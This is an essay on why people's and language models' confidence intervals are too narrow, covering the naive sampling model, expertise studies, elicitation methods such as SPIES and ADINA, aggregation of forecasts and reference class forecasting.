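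An influential experiment seemed to show that people know far more than a handful of cases. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict quantities such as human life spans and the box-office takings of films. The predictions closely matched those of a statistician who knew the real distribution of each quantity. If ordinary people know these distributions, they have no reason to base their intervals on four cases.

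Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) replied in a paper that reused the title and added the question "The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?". They pointed out that the answers that closely matched the real distributions were averages over many people. If each person consults a few cases of her own, individual answers will scatter widely, but the scatter will largely cancel in the average. In their simple models, two instances per person were enough to account for the accuracy of the group. This does not prove that people use two instances, since a model with more would also give accurate averages, but it removes the main reason for thinking that individuals must know the whole distribution.

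The estimates of two, five and fewer than ten cases all support the idea of a small sample, but they differ greatly in how often the resulting interval would contain the next case. The range of two cases contains it a third of the time, and the range of nine contains it 80% of the time.

Second estimates had about the same coverage as first estimates in the experiment reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*. Participants estimated each quantity twice, each time giving limits meant to contain 90% of the true values. Some used a particular strategy for the second estimate, such as considering why the first might be wrong. Average coverage in the different conditions was between 30% and 34% for the first estimates and between 31% and 35% for the second. Under the sampling model, a second estimate will have better coverage only if people add new cases to the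 old ones, rather than replace one small sample with another.

### Narrow intervals as an attempt to be useful

In two papers, published in 1995 and 1997, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued instead that people give narrow intervals because they are trying to be informative. A friend who asks when you will arrive wants to hear "between 5:00 and 5:30". An answer of "between noon and midnight" is likely to be right but useless. People carry this conversational habit into experiments, where the researcher counts only how often the intervals contain the true value.

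Kaesler and colleagues describe work in which Yaniv and Foster asked participants to choose between other people's estimates. Participants generally preferred a narrow interval that missed the true value to a broad one that contained it, and said the narrow one was more useful. The participants' own 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. When Yaniv and Foster told them how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach 95%, they said such intervals would be useless to anyone receiving them.

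On Yaniv and Foster's account, someone whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time may know quite well how uncertain she is. In terms of the interval score, she is just applying a penalty of 4 for each unit by which she misses, which is correct for a 50% interval, instead of the 20 required for a 90% interval.

Under the naive sampling model, by contrast, she doesn't know how uncertain she is. Researchers can test this by asking people afterwards how many of their intervals contained the true value. McKenzie and colleagues cite several studies that did this, and the answers consistently fell between the stated level and the actual coverage. If people narrowed their intervals knowing how often they would miss, they would report the actual coverage. If they estimated coverage from the same remembered cases, they would report the stated level. The results therefore allow for both explanations.

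Some of the other evidence fits poorly with Yaniv and Foster's account. If people narrow their intervals to help whoever receives them, changing what the receiver wants should change the width. But Kaesler and colleagues cite an unpublished study in which attempts to manipulate the receiver's purpose did not affect overprecision. People also fail to widen their intervals enough when researchers urge them to. And it is unclear why a student answering an experimenter's quiz would think the experimenter needs a useful answer, so Kaesler and colleagues looked for a personal trait that might also lead people to narrow their intervals.

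People who think too well of themselves do not seem more likely than others to give narrow intervals. Hilton and colleagues (2011) measured people's optimism, their sense of control over events, and their tendency to consider themselves better than average. None of these illusions was correlated with how badly people's intervals were calibrated. In the last study, however, the same illusions did predict miscalibration when people answered the same questions with probabilities instead of intervals.

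Yaniv and Foster also found that intervals with midpoints closer to the truth tended to be narrower, so coverage stayed roughly constant. It looks like people trade accuracy for informativeness at a fixed rate. If errors follow a normal curve, intervals with 50% coverage are about 1.7 times as wide as the average error, and intervals with 90% coverage are about 4.1 times as wide. Someone who always uses the lower ratio will have 50% coverage however well she knows the subject.

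But naive sampling produces the same pattern. If company incomes are twice as spread out in one region as in another, a small sample from the first region will give intervals twice as wide and midpoints twice as far from the truth, so coverage will not change. Hansson's earlier thesis, *Overconfidence and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Intervals*, derives this constant ratio of error to width from the model and reports that an experiment confirmed it. A constant ratio therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

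The two accounts differ more clearly about what happens when a person gains cases.

| What the person gains | Naive sampling model | Yaniv and Foster's account |
|---|---|---|
| More cases in long-term memory, but no more in mind at once | Same width, same coverage | Narrower if her guesses improve, similar coverage |
| More cases in mind at once | Wider, higher coverage | Narrower if her guesses improve, similar coverage |
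| A fact that points to a group of more similar cases | Narrower, same coverage | Narrower, similar coverage |

The two explanations for narrow intervals predict opposite changes in width only when someone holds more cases in mind at once. If her intervals simply reflect the cases she has in mind, using eight cases instead of four should make her 90% intervals 30% wider for evenly spread values and raise her coverage from 54% to 70%. If she is trying to be informative, the extra cases should lead her to give narrower intervals. Comparing people with different memory spans is only a rough test, because they also differ in reasoning ability and knowledge.

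Knowing that Burma is in Southeast Asia narrows the class more than knowing only that it is in Asia. The more specific fact is more useful, but under both accounts it also leads to a narrower interval. Neither account therefore gives a reason to expect experts' intervals to contain the true value more often than other people's.

### Experts and novices

McKenzie and colleagues compared experts with novices by testing 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. They gave everyone 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group served as experts on one topic and novices on the other. Half of the questions in each set were about percentages, such as the share of UCSD students who came from San Diego, and half were about quantities, such as the number of undergraduates.

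This design deals with a common problem in studies of expertise, which is that the groups differ in more than expertise. The professionals were older than the students, more of them were men, and they may have differed in how cautiously they answer any question. Because a cautious person gives wide intervals on both subjects, McKenzie and colleagues looked at whether each group did better on its own subject than expected from its performance on the other.

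On percentages, insiders' smaller errors and narrower intervals nearly cancelled out, so their coverage was 44% against the outsiders' 41%.

The result was different for the quantities. Insiders' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their intervals were not narrower, so the smaller errors improved coverage. Coverage was 43% for insiders and 36% for outsiders, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the difference came from the students' answers about the IT industry, where they made larger errors than the professionals and also gave narrower intervals.

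McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers explains this result. The true answers to the IT quantity questions averaged more than 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university questions. A student with no feel for figures in the billions may need an interval from one billion to a hundred billion but find it absurd to write that down. They expect experts and novices to have similar coverage usually, and consider the IT quantity questions an exception. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and many real forecasts involve quantities of unfamiliar size.

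The percentages fit both accounts of overprecision. A professional who is trying to be informative can give a narrower interval because her guess is better. Under naive sampling, she thinks of a few firms that resemble the one in the question, while a student thinks of a few companies of any kind. Both samples are small, so the two miss about equally often, but the professional's cases lie closer together, so her interval is narrower. The quantities fit less well, because neither account explains why insiders' guesses would improve without their intervals narrowing.

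McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results. The students correctly expected insiders to give narrower intervals with smaller errors, but they overestimated how often those intervals would contain the true value. They predicted 75% for insiders, when the actual figure was 44%, and 48% for outsiders, when it was 41%. Insiders' 90% intervals were thus only slightly more likely than outsiders' to contain the true value, so someone who consults an expert for that reason gains little.

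Studies of experts at work give broadly similar results. McKenzie and colleagues cite research by Önkal and others in which currency experts predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The experts' point forecasts tended to be better than those of well-informed novices, but the two groups' 90% intervals did not differ in width or in coverage, which was between 40% and 56%. In a study by Yates and others, graduate students in finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates, though the students assigned probabilities to fixed ranges instead of setting their own bounds.

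Auditors did much better in a study by Tomassini and others. When they estimated account balances in financial statements, their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the experimenters had trained them in detail on probability distributions and let them revise their answers after discussion. The study also had no novices for comparison, so it cannot show whether the auditors' good coverage came from experience or training.

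### Language models with more information

In recent work with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, researchers can give a forecaster more information without relying on its memory. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. They generated the questions from news articles, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026, and used only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025.

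All 11 models were overprecise. In the main test, where they could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. These figures are well above the 30% to 60% typical of people, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that the models are better calibrated. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

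Like people, the models gave wider intervals on questions where their midpoints were further from the truth, but they did not widen them enough. They also had trouble with large numbers, as McKenzie and colleagues suspected their students did. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but when it was over 100,000, most fell below 65% and several below 50%.

Qin and Andriushchenko compared the search condition with two simpler ones, one that gave the model only the question and another that added some background, such as a sentence explaining that a silver deficit arises when demand exceeds supply. Background generally improved both coverage and a version of the interval score calculated on logarithms, which keeps questions with huge answers from dominating the average. Search improved both measures further, with larger gains for weaker open-weight models,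 such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, than for the leading models.

Search may not have improved coverage for some of the leading models. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search. It was between 76% and 78% in a separate comparison, where Qin and Andriushchenko gave it only the background and varied how much it reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage was 68% with search and between 70% and 73% without it. These gaps are small enough that chance or differences in the set-up could account for most of them, but there is no sign here that a news archive brings a strong model much closer to 90%.

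Some of the improvement from search probably came from looking up answers. One sample question is how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments had settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model that found the right article would not have needed to forecast. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recalling a fact, but at least this one remained.

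Coverage was about 86% when models made one round of searches and 65% when they made five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this reflects the difficulty of the questions, because the models decided for themselves when to continue and would have searched longest where the answer was hardest to find. This is the most likely explanation, but it means the effect of additional searching cannot be measured from these figures. Measuring it would require setting the number of searches at random.

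The effect of more reasoning varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage was best at medium effort and fell slightly, to 76%, at high effort.

A language model can take in many articles at once, so a limit of four remembered cases cannot explain why these intervals are too narrow. Something else must be able to cause overprecision, even if small samples cause it in people. But the experiment didn't test the effect of giving a forecaster more reference cases. The articles were mostly news about the quantity being forecast, which helps to locate the midpoint, and they may not have included a record of how similar quantities had turned out. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that the stronger models may need structured reasoning about historical baselines more than they need further access to recent information.

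## Ways of asking that widen the interval

If people set narrow intervals because they consult only a few cases, researchers might be able to widen the intervals by changing the question. Several methods replace the single request for a range with a series of smaller questions. Each question may prompt the forecaster to search her memory again. If she recalls cases she missed the first time, her interval can widen without anyone telling her to widen it.

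Searching again doesn't automatically widen the interval, because the forecaster has to add the new cases to the old ones, as with second estimates. If she takes her lower bound from one sample of four Asian countries and her upper bound from a new sample of four, each bound is on average where a single sample would have put it, so the interval is no wider. A question can also help by steering her towards different cases. For example, asking for a very low value might make her think of small countries.

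### Separate bounds and a best guess

Soll and Klayman compared asking for a single range with asking for two separate bounds. In their first experiment, 32 people answered 50 questions with 80% intervals, which contained the correct answer 48% of the time overall. Coverage was 39% when people gave a single range. For separate bounds, people first gave a figure they thought had a 90% chance of being too low, then one they thought had a 90% chance of being too high, and coverage was 57%.

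Soll and Klayman suggest that people who consider the two bounds separately sample their knowledge twice. The size of the improvement fits this idea well. For evenly spread values, the naive sampling model predicts that 80% intervals will contain the true value 40% of the time with three cases and 57% with six, so people performed as if the question about each bound had brought three cases to mind and they had used all six. But coverage alone cannot show how many cases people had in mind, and the match may be a coincidence.

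Soll and Klayman had also given these participants the average, minimum and maximum of the class each question came from, which is more than most forecasters know. Anyone who copied down the minimum and maximum would have captured the true values. The participants were still overprecise, which counts against the simplest version of the naive sampling model, in which people stop at the smallest and largest cases they remember because they don't know of any others. They apparently thought they could place the item within the class more exactly than they could.

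Asking for a median, or best guess, as well can also help. Soll and Klayman found that intervals contained the true value more often when people gave a low, a high and a best estimate, though overprecision varied substantially from one subject to another.

However, separate bounds don't always improve coverage. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead in several formats. Their 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time whether they gave a single range or separate 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles. The separate bounds averaged about 33°F apart and the single ranges about 24°F wide, but eight very wide answers account for part of that difference. Since everyone used both formats, an answer in one may have influenced the answer in the other.

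Extra questions also take effort. Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring*, studied a market in which users forecast world events by editing a shared probability. They required half of the people who registered to give a highest, a lowest and a best estimate before they could see or edit the shared probability. Of the 1,275 people in that group, 80 went on to edit a forecast, compared with 145 of the 1,276 who could edit straight away. The first group's edits were somewhat more accurate, but chance could explain the difference. Because users estimated probabilities of events rather than quantities, the experiment is better evidence that extra questions reduce participation than of how they affect coverage.

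### Assigning probabilities to the whole range

Haran and colleagues propose asking far more than two or three questions. In their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), the forecaster sees the whole range of possible answers divided into boxes and gives each box a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%. For a temperature, the boxes might be 40–49°F, 50–59°F and so on, with one open-ended box at each end.

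A program then works out her 90% interval. It starts with the box she considers most likely and adds neighbouring boxes until one more would take the total above 90%, then adds just enough of that box to reach 90%. The forecaster evaluates each box instead of choosing the bounds herself, and the naive sampling model predicts that people evaluate intervals better than they produce them. She also has to consider temperatures that might not otherwise have occurred to her.

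Coverage of 90% intervals was higher with the boxes in all three of the experiments that Haran and colleagues ran.

| Quantity | Interval stated directly | Interval calculated from boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, the calculated intervals averaged 32°F wide, about a third wider than the ranges people stated directly. Their midpoints were not significantly closer to the truth, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from the extra width.

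The two temperature experiments gave the boxes an advantage because the actual temperatures were near the middle of the scale. In Pittsburgh, the closed boxes ran from 40°F to 109°F, and the temperatures were between 67°F and 73°F. In the Washington experiment, which had 116 participants, both versions of the scale were centred on about 35°F, and the temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. Someone who knew nothing about the weather could have done well by favouring the middle boxes. People who stated a range directly had no such hint.

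The experiment on presidents removed most of this advantage. Haran and colleagues asked 334 people when each of 16 presidents was first elected. People gave direct intervals for half of the presidents, and for the rest they used ten boxes, one for each decade of the twentieth century. Everyone knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999, and the true years were spread across the century. The boxes doubled the average width of the intervals, from 18 years to 36, and raised coverage by 23 percentage points. This is the strongest evidence that the method helps, although coverage was still 13 points below the stated level.

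The width of the interval also depends on how many boxes the researcher provides. In the Washington experiment, some people had ten main boxes and others had twenty. If people were reporting a settled belief, those with twenty should have used about twice as many boxes as those with ten. They gave a non-zero probability to 6.4 boxes on average, compared with 4.2 for those with ten, so finer boxes produced narrower intervals.

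The simpler remedy of letting people answer as usual and then multiplying every interval by a fixed number would not work well, because the right number varies too much. If errors follow a normal curve, the direct intervals for Pittsburgh needed to be about 1.5 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, while those for Washington needed to be more than four times as wide, although both groups were forecasting a temperature a month ahead. Only 24 people gave direct intervals for Washington, so the second figure is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), takes the same view of the research in general. He thinks no mathematical correction will work consistently, but some psychological methods might help a lot.

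### Whether the boxes change what people believe

A calculated interval can widen even if the forecaster is no less sure of her estimate. Hu and Simmons (2023) point out in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that people who see ten boxes may feel obliged to put some probability in most of them, including boxes for values they consider impossible.

Even small probabilities placed in unlikely boxes can widen an interval a lot. Imagine someone who is certain that a president was first elected in the 1960s. Asked directly, she answers 1960 to 1969. Given ten boxes, one for each decade, she puts 2% in each of the other nine just because they are there, which leaves 82% on the 1960s. To reach 90%, the program has to add four more decades at 2% each, so her interval grows from 10 years to 50 although her opinion hasn't changed.

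To get around this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten studies with preregistered main analyses, participants predicted the results of upcoming sports games or the preferences of other respondents. Some then filled in boxes, and all participants said how likely their best guess was to be right or close to right. If the boxes reduce overprecision, the people who filled them in should have been less sure of their guesses.

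People who filled in the boxes were usually more confident in their guesses. In one study, people predicted how many points a basketball team would score, and those who had filled in boxes put the chance that their guess was within five points of the result about five percentage points higher. In another study, with 1,816 participants, confidence rose by a similar amount whether people filled in the boxes before or after guessing. Their guesses were no more accurate, so the extra confidence was unwarranted. The boxes also produced wider 90% intervals in most of the studies where Hu and Simmons compared widths.

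Hu and Simmons think that assigning probabilities to the outcomes reinforces what people already believe, because they see themselves marking most outcomes as unlikely. Their last two studies support this. Confidence rose among participants who ticked the ranges that might contain the answer and then assigned probabilities to them, but did not change significantly among those who only ticked the ranges.

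The two results can both be true, because they concern different parts of the forecast. A person can raise the probability she gives to being within five points of her guess from 60% to 64% and still have a wider 90% interval, if she spreads the remaining 36% further out. For a manufacturer deciding how large a factory to build, the wider interval may be worth having whatever the marketing staff believe, since it contains the actual sales more often. But in that case the improvement comes mostly from how the method records the forecaster's answer, and it gives little support to the idea that she has recalled more cases.

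If using the boxes changes how people think in a lasting way, it should also affect the intervals they state later. In the experiment on presidents, intervals that people stated directly after using the boxes were 21 years wide on average, compared with 16 for people who hadn't used them yet. In what they describe as a cleaner test, Hu and Simmons found no such effect.

Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, reports three further experiments on this point. In one, practice with the boxes improved later intervals even when the two questions had no content in common. In another, the practice helped people who had seen fairly uniform values but had to judge a wide range, and did not help people who had seen varied values. If the boxes worked by bringing more varied cases to mind, people with varied cases to recall should have benefited too. Haran concludes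 that the benefit comes from doubt, which arises when people notice a conflict between the narrow set of values they know and the wide range they have to judge.

### Adjusting an interval until its probability is right

People often trust an interval less when they look at it again. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. They set the intervals at a stated confidence level, such as 90%, but afterwards expected a much smaller share of them, such as 50%, to contain the true value.

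Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned this difference into a method in *Subjective Probability Intervals*. Haran and colleagues call it adaptive interval assessment, or ADINA. The researcher fixes the confidence level in advance, say 90%, and presents an interval around some starting value. The forecaster says how likely the interval is to contain the true value, without having to come up with any bounds herself. If she answers 60%, the next interval is wider, and if she answers 95%, it is narrower. This continues until her answer matches the confidence level.

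The starting value can be the forecaster's own guess, another person's guess or a random number. Under the naive sampling model, this choice affects the probability she gives the interval around it. The cases that led to her own guess tend to lie close to it, so if she recalls the same ones again, she will find them inside the interval and give it too high a probability. A random number avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on the cases she recalls.

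Under the model, the method falls somewhat short of its 90% target even with fresh cases at every step, because the forecaster can stop too soon. Suppose she first sees an interval that contains half of the countries in the class, and each later interval contains another tenth of them. At each step she recalls four countries at random, and she accepts the first interval that contains all four. Each of her judgements is unbiased, but an interval that contains only 70% of the countries still has a 24% chance of containing all four. On average, the interval she accepts contains about 79% of the class, compared with about 54% if she set a 90% interval from four cases herself.

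The experiments support this, since the intervals Winman and colleagues obtained were less overprecise than those people produced directly. But when the same people went back to stating bounds, their intervals were as narrow as before. The sampling model would predict this, because the method changes how people use the few cases they recall but doesn't increase the number they recall the next time.

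### Starting with nearer dates

Forecasters can also make three-month and six-month forecasts before making a one-year forecast. Haran describes work by Bearden, Gaba, Jain and Mukherjee that used this method, and groups it with others that modestly reduced overprecision.

Asking about nearer dates as well could widen the final interval by bringing different events to mind for each period. It also reminds the forecaster that uncertainty grows with time. If a share price moves independently from one quarter to the next, the standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of the number of quarters. Someone who gives a range of $5 either side of her guess for three months should give about $7 for six months and $10 for a year. If the quarterly changes tend to go in the same direction, the range for a year should be wider still, up to $20 either side. A forecaster who thinks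 only about the year as a whole could easily write down $7 without noticing that the first six months alone call for about that much.

The calculation depends on the first range being right. If the three-month range is half as wide as it should be, doubling it gives a one-year range that is too narrow by the same proportion. Starting with nearer dates can therefore correct a mistake about how fast uncertainty grows, but not overprecision in the nearest forecast.

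### Asking for more cases or more reasons

The most direct test would ask some people to list more analogues than others before giving an interval, and then compare coverage. No published experiment seems to have done this, though it would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask half of the participants to write down four Asian countries with their populations and the other half to write down eight, then ask everyone for a 90% interval for Burma's population. If people used all the cases they had listed and nothing else, coverage would be 54% in the first group and 70% in the second, according to the model's figures for evenly spread values.

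The most closely related experiments asked people for reasons or extra guesses, with mixed results. Haran and colleagues describe a study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people chose between two answers and said how sure they were. Those who first had to consider evidence against their choice were less confident. But nobody in that study set bounds, so it does not show that considering reasons widens intervals.

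*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that asking people to think again, either by considering the opposite or by estimating a quantity in parts, did not noticeably raise the coverage of their intervals. Most of the intervals that missed were too high. The scale had a lower limit but no upper one, so people could overestimate by much more than they could underestimate.

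Asking for several guesses can backfire. In two of their studies, Hu and Simmons asked people for their best, second-best and third-best guesses of the same quantity. They expected this to make people less sure of their best guess, but confidence in it rose by about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. More cases could still help, because people can make several guesses without considering any new cases. Someone who bases three guesses about Burma on the same four countries may, if the guesses are close together, take their agreement as a sign that the first was right.

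None of these studies shows that questions can bring enough extra cases to mind for 90% intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. A forecaster who looks up cases in a written record doesn't have to rely on memory to find them.

### Combining several forecasters

Asking more people also adds cases. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, took individual intervals from two earlier sets of experiments, including Soll and Klayman's, and combined them using four simple rules. They found that group intervals can be less overconfident than individual ones. How much wider the group interval is depends on what one averages.

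Suppose two people forecast the date of an AI milestone. One gives a 90% interval of 2027 to 2031, and the other gives 2033 to 2045. Averaging the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives 2030 to 2038. This interval is 8 years wide, the average of the original widths of 4 and 12, so the forecasters' disagreement does not widen it.

Averaging probabilities means taking each possible date and averaging the chances that the two forecasters give of the milestone arriving by then. If both forecasts follow normal curves, the first has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 2/1.645, or 1.22 years, and the second has a mean of 2039 and a standard deviation of 3.65 years. The combined chance that the milestone arrives by date *x* is

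$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-2029}{1.22}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-2039}{3.65}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. The upper bound is the date with a combined 5% chance beyond it. The first forecaster gives practically no chance of a date that late, so the second must give 10%, which puts the bound 1.28 of her standard deviations above 2039, at about 2044. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is the date that the first forecaster gives a 10% chance of coming before, about 2027. The combined interval, 2027 to 2044, is twice as wide as the one from averaging the bounds.

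The difference is larger than the widths suggest. Averaging the two forecasters' bounds gives a 90% interval of 2030 to 2038, but the first forecaster gives only a 21% chance that the milestone will arrive in that period and the second gives 39%, for an average of about 30%.

The wider interval is justified in this example because the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong with the forecasts. If both forecasters were well calibrated and their errors were independent, their midpoints would be ten or more years apart less than 1% of the time. At least one of them is probably too sure, and since we don't know which, it makes sense to allow for either forecast being right.

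But averaging probabilities makes the combined interval too wide when each forecaster's intervals are already the right width. The next table shows the coverage of combined 90% intervals for two equally accurate forecasters with normally distributed errors.

| Forecasters | Each alone | Averaging bounds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right width, independent errors | 90% | 98% | 99% |
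| Half the right width, independent errors | 59% | 76% | 88% |
| Half the right width, identical errors | 59% | 59% | 59% |

When two forecasters are well calibrated, averaging their probabilities and averaging their bounds both give intervals that are too wide. The forecasters' errors partly cancel, so the combined midpoint is more accurate than either forecaster's own, but the interval does not narrow to match. When the forecasters are as overprecise as people in experiments often are, averaging probabilities raises coverage almost to the stated level, while averaging bounds makes up only a little over half of the shortfall. Averaging probabilities is therefore better for typical human intervals, unless a record shows that the forecasters are already well calibrated.

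Neither method helps when the errors are identical. Real forecasters share part of their error even if they have never spoken to each other. For example, if Burma is unusually large for an Asian country, everyone who reasons from typical Asian countries will guess too low.

In the naive sampling model, coverage can depend on how people's forecasts are combined. Suppose many people each recall four cases from a class whose values are evenly spread, and each gives a 90% interval that contains the true value 54% of the time. Averaging their bounds leaves coverage at 54%, however many people take part, because the average interval spans the same share of the class as the individual intervals do on average. If two of them pool their cases and all eight are different, a 90% interval from the combined list has 70% coverage. Averaging the two people's probabilities has nearly the same effect, because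 each person's probabilities reflect the cases she recalled.

The gain therefore depends on people remembering different cases. If two forecasters both estimate when AI will match human programmers by recalling chess and Go, they will give much the same interval, and combining their answers will hardly widen it.

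## Intervals built from recorded cases, and how many are enough

A forecaster with a written record doesn't have to rely on memory, and a list of forty past rail projects will include some she would never have thought of. Predicting a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar projects is called reference class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, helped turn it into a procedure for governments.

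Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Its estimate took what Kahneman calls the inside view, which starts from the details of the project, while the expert's answer took the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out.

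The expert knew these figures but didn't use them until someone asked. They came from memory, and published versions of the story disagree about them. Jørgensen and Moløkken quote a version in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* in which most of the other teams had failed and the successful ones took five to nine years. A written list would have shown which figures were right. In both versions, far more than 5% of teams never finished, so a 90% interval for the completion date with 5% in each tail has no finite upper bound.

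### From a list of outcomes to an interval

Flyvbjerg describes a method in which the forecaster chooses a class of past projects, tabulates their outcomes, and then compares the new project with that distribution. The class must include enough projects to give meaningful statistics, but they must still be comparable with the new one.

Suppose a city expects a rail line to cost £200 million. Its planners find 19 completed rail projects and calculate each one's cost overrun as a percentage of its forecast, so that large and small projects can be compared. From lowest to highest, the overruns are −10, −2, 4, 8, 12, 17, 21, 26, 30, 35, 40, 45, 51, 57, 64, 72, 90, 119 and 170%. These figures are invented, but their average of 44.7% matches the one Flyvbjerg gives for rail projects. His averages are 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads.

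If the new project is a random member of the class, the range formula gives a 90% interval from the lowest to the highest of the 19 overruns, here £180 million to £540 million. The second lowest and second highest give an 80% interval, from £196 million to £438 million. The median overrun of 35% gives a central estimate of £270 million. If the city will accept at most a one-in-five chance of running over budget, it should use the sixteenth-lowest overrun, 72%, and set aside £344 million.

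The last step is to adjust for the project at hand. As Flyvbjerg explains, this means moving the forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widening her interval towards the interval for the class. How far to move depends on how well such guesses have predicted outcomes before, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats as a step of its own. If *r* is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes, and guesses vary as much as outcomes do, the usual regression formulas for normal distributions are

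$$\text{adjusted guess} = m + r\,(g - m), \qquad \text{adjusted spread} = s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where *g* is the forecaster's guess, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the class.

Suppose the city's engineers expect an overrun of 10%, against a class average of about 45%. If engineers' past guesses had a correlation of 0.4 with actual overruns, the adjusted guess is 31%, and the spread around it is still 92% of the spread for the class. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the spread is 60% of the class's. Knowing the project well can therefore improve the central estimate a lot without justifying a much narrower interval.

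Planners can also adjust for unusual risk, but doing so can reintroduce optimism. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) argues that an unbiased assessment of a project's own risks should either match the outside view or be supported by very clear evidence of why the project differs.

Edinburgh's tram was an early test of the method. In 2004 the forecast cost of Tram Line 2 was £320 million, made up of a £256 million base cost and a £64 million contingency. Reviewers applied new government guidelines based on past rail projects and estimated that the line had a 50% chance of costing no more than £357 million and an 80% chance of costing no more than £400 million. The line opened in 2014 at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices.

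One project in five should exceed the 80% figure, so the miss alone doesn't discredit the method, but it was a very large miss. If the logarithms of costs followed a normal curve through those two figures, there would have been only a 5% chance of a cost above roughly £450 million. The reviewers had warned that their figures were probably too low. The guidelines were meant for projects at the point of a decision to build, and Edinburgh's was at an earlier stage, when more can still go wrong. Although the reference class contained the right kind of project, a longer list of the same projects would not have corrected for that difference in stage.

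### Intervals from a forecaster's own past errors

Software teams can apply the same method to their own estimates, and researchers have measured its coverage there. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg first find past projects whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one. They then calculate the error of each past estimate and apply the 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles of those errors to the new estimate.

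The method divides each error by the smaller of the estimate and the actual effort, so that estimates three times too low and three times too high count equally, as +2 and −2. Suppose the 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles of past errors are −0.5 and 1.5, and the new estimate is 100 hours. The interval then runs from 100/1.5, or 67 hours, to 100 × 2.5, or 250 hours. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because past estimates were more often too low. The method corrects both the central estimate and the width, and it works whether the estimate came from a person or a formula.

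Jørgensen and Sjøberg first tried this on 145 completed software tasks, which they sorted into four groups by size and by how people had estimated them. For each task, they built an interval from the estimation errors on the other tasks in its group. The 90% intervals contained the actual effort 85% of the time, and the 60% intervals 58% of the time. These intervals were much better calibrated than most of the human intervals described so far.

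The remaining shortfall is about what we would expect from groups of 16 to 56 tasks. If the fractiles are interpolated as the naive sampling model assumes, groups of those sizes should give average coverage of 85% for 90% intervals and 57% for 60% intervals. The method treats a sample as the population, as people do in that model, but its samples are large enough that this mistake lowers coverage by only a few percentage points.

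A second test compared the method with people's judgment. Thirteen software professionals estimated the effort for ten tasks that another organization had already completed, and gave a 90% interval for each. They could consult a small database of earlier tasks, and after each estimate they learned the actual effort. Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared the professionals' intervals for the last five tasks with two calculated sets, one based on each person's earlier errors and the other on a regression of effort on the amount of code.

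| Source of the 90% interval | Coverage | Median width as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's judgment | 68% | 1.3 |
| Professional's own past errors | 82% | 2.8 |
| Regression formula | 80% | 6.0 |
| Past errors of the regression | 80% | 1.6 |

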